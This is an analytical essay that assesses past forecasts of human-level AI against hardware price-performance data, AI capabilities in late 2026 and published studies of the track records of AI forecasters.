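Turing's forecast for the year 2000 shows why predictions about hardware and intelligence should be judged separately. Fifty years in advance, he expected computers to have storage equivalent to 125 megabytes, which is roughly what an ordinary personal computer had by 2000. But no program of the time could pass for a person as often as he predicted, and that part of his forecast was off by a couple of decades.

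### What 1,000 dollars has bought

Scoring a hardware forecast requires deciding which operations to count, because a chip works faster when it handles numbers less precisely. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares graphics chips, which do most AI work, at 32-bit precision, or about seven decimal digits. That is a sensible standard for comparing chips of different ages, although newer chips often also have faster, less precise modes.

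The GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, makes a convenient yardstick because it cost $999 at its launch in 2025. According to the maker's specification, Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080*, it has 10,752 cores that run at up to 2.62 gigahertz. Each core can do two operations per cycle, so the card's top speed is

10,752 × 2 × 2.62 billion = 56 trillion operations per second

or 5.6 × 10^13. For earlier years, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* gives a doubling time of 2.95 years for the best graphics chips. Working back from 2025 at that rate, $1,000 bought about 1.4 × 10^13 operations per second in 2019 and 1.7 × 10^12 in 2010. These are estimates from a trend and could easily be out by a factor of two. They also cover only the card and not the computer around it.

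The price of computing for households rose in 2026. TechSpot (2026) puts the low point for graphics card prices in November 2025. By late October 2026, card prices had risen 35 percent in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). Stockton reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026) that the RTX 5080, which launched at $999, then cost about twice as much. So $1,000 now buys about half of one card's computing power, or 2.8 × 10^13 operations per second.

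| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened (32-bit for the $1,000 figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million before 2010 | About $6,000 of graphics chips could do it in 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $1,000 by 2030 | Reached by about 2019 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 in the 2020s | 2.8 × 10^13 in late 2026 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 around 2020 | 1.4 × 10^13 in 2019, about 1,400 times less |
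| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 in the fastest supercomputer in 2004–2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L passed it in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 in the fastest supercomputer in 2015–2024 | Reached by the early 2020s |

Moravec's 1998 figure is the hardest to score. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so his $1,000 corresponds to a whole card today, and he was right to within a factor of two. He was too cautious if the measure is Nvidia's rating of the same card for very low-precision AI work, which is 1,801 trillion operations per second. At that rate, even half a card has nine times the computing power he forecast. AI models tolerate low precision well, which is a reason to accept the higher count, but a card reaches it only in one kind of calculation. Moravec also thought the brain held about 100 million megabytes, and the card has 16,000 megabytes of memory, about 6,000 times less.

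Even counting low-precision operations, $1,000 buys about a twentieth of the computing power Kurzweil predicted, six years after his target date. A critic's blog post, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), compared his figure with an expensive Apple desktop, which had about a thousandth of the predicted power.

The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* nevertheless judges that many of his claims about computing power "have landed on dimes". It says price-performance has improved by a factor of 20 quadrillion in 80 years, which is a doubling about every 18 months. That supports his general claim of exponential growth. But he thought the doubling time had already shrunk to a year and would keep shrinking. Over twenty years, doubling every 12 months instead of every 18 gives 100 times as much improvement.

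Computing power per dollar has grown faster for companies than for households. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* averages the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, weighted by spending, and finds that their performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. A forecaster who follows the $1,000 machine is tracking what households buy, but company purchases are now the better guide.

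### What AI does in late 2026

Of the dates predicted for machine intelligence, only Turing's has passed. In his 1988 book, Moravec gave 2028 for human equivalence and about 2038 for a robot that could work alongside people. Kurzweil gave 2029, and Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent. Any assessment is therefore provisional, based on comparing what AI does now with what one would expect a few years before those dates.

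The best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

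The second proof bears on an old objection to hardware forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) divided forecasts into those that rely on grind, meaning hard work and money, and those that rely on insight. It classed "Moore's law hence AI" as a pure grind argument, which is valid only if the forecaster shows that AI needs no new insights. Forecasters often skip that step. The paper's example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody could say how long it would take to prove, and its age was some evidence that a proof was not close.

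Fourteen years later, AI helped to find one. Computing power alone was not enough, because people needed insights to build that AI. Still, it is now harder to argue that no amount of computing can produce insight.

Experts disagreed about whether this would happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2025 poll about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter put it at 30 percent. AI solved one of the problems about a year after the poll.

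The same models still make mistakes that few people would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

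That pattern would not have surprised Moravec, who thought seeing was much harder than reasoning and that AI researchers had underestimated how hard it was. But he expected machines to acquire the abilities of a lizard before those of a mathematician.

### Whether this is human level

The verdict depends heavily on the definition:

| Meaning of "human level" | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Often passes for a person in five minutes of conversation | Yes |
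| Does most intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person, taken one at a time | Probably |
| Holds down most intellectual jobs as dependably as a typical person | Not yet |
| Matches the median worker in 95 percent of all occupations | No |
| Outperforms people at every task | No |

According to The New Republic, Kurzweil said that an AI in 2024 already had to make itself seem less capable to pass as human in conversation, because a person wouldn't know so much or answer so fast.

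The definition used here, doing most intellectual work at least as well as a typical person, falls between the second row and the third. A typical person can't prove a theorem or write a large program, so comparing the two task by task favours the machine. But a job combines many tasks, and a machine that does each one well may still do the job badly. A bookkeeper, for example, has to notice that an invoice looks odd, remember what the client said in March and ask someone before making an expensive mistake.

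The RAND report is itself an example. Language models did the main drafting in late 2025, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The drafts repeatedly cited plausible-sounding papers that did not exist. Whether the models did "most of the work" depends on whether that means writing the text or being responsible for it.

The forecasts also vary by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly the same.

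Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 looks good if "human level" refers to tasks, and possible if it refers to intellectual jobs. If it refers to the large majority of all occupations, including plumbing and nursing, three years seems very short. Moravec's forecast of 2038 for a robot with human perception and movement has a better chance under that definition, simply because it allows more time. Moravec and Kurzweil wrote loosely enough to make it tempting to pick the definition after seeing the result, but no forecaster should be allowed to do that.

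### Studies of earlier forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala carried out the study behind the common remark that AI is always twenty years away. They started with a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median for a group of experts. If a forecaster had dated only partial AI or superintelligent AI, Armstrong kept that date unadjusted.

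The dates varied widely, and some forecasts from the same period were fifty years apart. Of 62 experts, 21 expected AI 16 to 25 years after they wrote, as did 13 of 33 non-experts. The expert forecasts looked almost identical to the non-expert ones, and to the 15 forecasts that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing, and that people should attach much more uncertainty to any date for AI.

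They also tested the theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory failed, as only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan they could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death.

The clustering is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. An honest forecaster who sees a 3.4 percent chance of AI every year and learns nothing new will give a median date twenty years away in 1960, in 1980 and in 2000. The comparison with failed forecasts is also flawed, because only old forecasts or ones with early dates could have failed by 2012. And Armstrong replaced ranges with their midpoints, so we can't tell from the data whether forecasters who admitted doubt did better.

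Muehlhauser (2016) found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in the database came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The organisation that paid for the search for forecasts had links with two of those groups. Searching the machine learning literature instead might have produced quite different dates.

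Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level machines published from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power until it matched the brain's. Most of the field had stopped naming dates after the embarrassing forecasts of the 1960s, such as the mathematician I. J. Good's guess of 1978 for machines that would transform science.

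Kurzweil's forecasts have been examined most closely. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split his 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them in random order. The volunteers counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They judged 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Many of the statements were quite specific, so 42 percent is a respectable score. In investigations that Kurzweil commissioned himself, he scored 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147 on another count.

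Armstrong and colleagues concluded that people should trust Kurzweil's trend lines more than his judgement, because someone who grades his own predictions so generously is not learning from his mistakes. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse. This time 34 volunteers marked 105 statements. About half the marks were plainly "false", and only a quarter were true or weakly true. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* lists the average for each statement. His predictions about virtual reality did especially badly. For instance, the volunteers agreed unanimously that telephone calls did not routinely include three-dimensional images. These results don't test his date for human-level AI, but they show that someone can predict the growth of computing power well and still make many errors about what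 people will do with it.

The 2026 survey of methods takes a similar view. It rates trends in computing power as a highly robust signal, but warns that computing is "necessary but not sufficient", and it rates predictions of a specific year low for robustness. One reason it gives is that nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, which will arrive at most once. Forecasters who do well on questions that resolve next year may do badly on this one.

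### Whether a correct date would vindicate the method

Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2029 and everyone agrees that it has. How much credit would the hardware forecast deserve?

A likelihood ratio gives a way to answer. It compares how probable an outcome was according to one theory with how probable it was according to another. Take an invented case in which the hardware method gave a 30 percent chance that AI would arrive between 2025 and 2035. A rival rule spreads its probability evenly over a century, so it gave the same ten years 10 percent. If AI arrives in the window, the ratio is

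30% ÷ 10% = 3

and the success favours the method three to one. A person who had thought the two equally good should now have 75 percent confidence in the method. One who had started at 10 percent, with odds of one to nine, moves to three to nine, or 25 percent. That is a real gain, but it leaves the sceptic a sceptic.

If the window passes without AI, the ratio is 70 to 90, which counts only mildly against the method, because the forecast gave AI only a 30 percent chance of arriving in that window.

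The ratio also depends on which forecaster Moravec is compared with. Yudkowsky behaved as though AI would probably come well before 2050, and he rejected brain estimates. If he would also have given the window 30 percent, its success doesn't favor Moravec's forecast over his. Moravec and Kurzweil both extended the same price curve, so they don't count as two separate successes, and their ratios of three can't be multiplied together.

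If 95 forecasts are spread evenly over a century, about ten will fall in any given decade by chance, so some will be right whichever of those decades human-level machine intelligence arrives in. Moravec alone gave 2020, 2028, 2038 and 2050 at various times. In his defence, he and Waltz were nearly the only people publishing dates in the 1970s and 1980s, so their forecasts from that period were not picked from a large group in hindsight. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999, so his date has come closer every year, unlike a forecast that is always twenty years away.

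A forecast can also come out right because two errors cancel. Suppose a driver expects to reach a town in two hours, believing it is 200 kilometres away and the car will average 100 kilometres an hour. If the town is 100 kilometres away and traffic moves at 50 kilometres an hour, the driver still arrives on time, but that gives no reason to trust similar estimates for the next trip.

If AI reaches human level in 2029, Kurzweil will have named the right year with a calculation that was wrong in both its main parts. He overestimated how much computing a dollar would buy by a factor of about a thousand, which is ten doublings, or almost thirty years at the rate Epoch AI found for the best graphics chips. He also did not expect companies to spend around a billion dollars to train a single model, which is a million times the $1,000 in his forecast and more than makes up the shortfall. He expected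 the software to come from scans of the brain, but it came mostly from training networks on text.

Moravec's forecast has held up better, since his hardware figure was about right. But he expected intelligent machines to arrive when powerful enough computers became cheap. He didn't foresee that a company could build one enormous machine and rent it to a billion people by the minute. This means AI can arrive before a computer with the brain's power costs $1,000, so the agreement between his hardware date and the present boom is partly a coincidence.

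A fair test would therefore check the reasoning as well as the date. The method depends on capability rising as computing grows, which has mostly happened. It also depends on matching the brain's operations being the deciding factor, which no one has confirmed and which a correct date in 2029 would not confirm. By contrast, forecasters who allowed for better algorithms have so far reasoned closer to what happened, but Cotra's central date was probably too late.

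### The critics' record

Critics have made fewer dated claims than forecasters, so they have had fewer chances to be wrong. In 1977 John McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take five to 500 years. He was honest about his uncertainty, but his estimate can't be proved wrong until 2477.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made riskier predictions in a 1965 report, arguing that the AI programs of the day would run into trouble with ambiguity, pattern recognition and common sense. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers at the time mostly ignored or misdescribed it. But Dreyfus also wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent ones. Armstrong and colleagues point out that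 computers went on to win at chess and to translate most texts tolerably. Dreyfus understood what was wrong with the methods of 1965 but assumed that nobody would find others.

A 1972 survey gives some idea of what less famous experts thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent within 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. Only the last group can still be right, but their forecast had no end date, so it would be equally correct if such machines arrived in 2029 or in 3000.

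Forecasts that human-level AI would take centuries have done badly. In 2008 Aaronson guessed that it would need many more centuries or even millennia. Eighteen years later he was writing about AI proofs of major conjectures in his own field. This doesn't strictly refute his guess, because he allowed for surprises and AI progress may still stall, but the likelihood ratio applies to his forecast too. To use invented numbers, someone who expected human-level AI to take a thousand years would have given perhaps a 1 percent chance of such proofs by 2026, and someone who expected it around 2030 might have given 30 percent. The proofs would then favor the shorter forecast by thirty to one.

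Crowd forecasts have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected artificial general intelligence in about 2070 when asked in 2020, and in about 2033 when asked in early 2026. The site uses an easier definition than most, but that does not explain a shift of nearly four decades.

Rodney Brooks has set a better example than most people on either side. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight that run to 2050. A year later he began scoring them publicly in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), and he promised to continue. If Moravec's critics had done the same in 1988, it would be much easier to judge who understood the subject.

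### Why some people still doubt that human level is near

AI researchers have mistaken a narrow success for a general one before. Muehlhauser quotes an account of young scientists in the 1950s and 1960s who believed that anyone who grasped the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought. The computer that eventually beat the world champion could do almost nothing else.

AI's progress in mathematics and programming may be a poor guide to its progress elsewhere, as its progress in chess was. A computer can check a proof line by line and can run a program to see if it works, so developers can let a model practise millions of times. Most intellectual work can't be checked this way. No quick test can show whether a company chose the right strategy or a teacher explained fractions well. On this view, AI has advanced furthest where feedback is easiest to get.

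The reliability figures also support the doubters. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time and can't catch its own mistakes, it will finish a 30-step job without an error only 40 percent of the time. People also make mistakes, but they usually notice when something has gone badly wrong. Programming is the work AI does best, and Google DeepMind has strong reasons to automate it. But Decrypt reported in October 2026 that although AI wrote most of the production code there, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

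No one knows how far machines still are from human level. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a system that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be very close or very far, depending on what the last 20 percent contains. Another year of training may be enough if what remains is reading blurry diagrams and answering trick questions, but current methods may lack something important if it is learning a new job over several months, as any employee does.

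This is a good argument against saying that machines have already reached human level, but a less convincing one for saying that they are far from it. The chess computer of 1997 could only play chess, whereas the models that prove theorems also write programs, translate and summarise contracts. Their weak points also keep changing, and scores of 96 to 98 percent on questions built from earlier failures don't suggest a limit they can't get past.

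Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a leading sceptic, argues that language models can never reach human level because they lack a model of the physical world and cannot plan. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. His shorter estimates run from the late 2020s to about 2034, close to the dates Moravec and Kurzweil originally gave.
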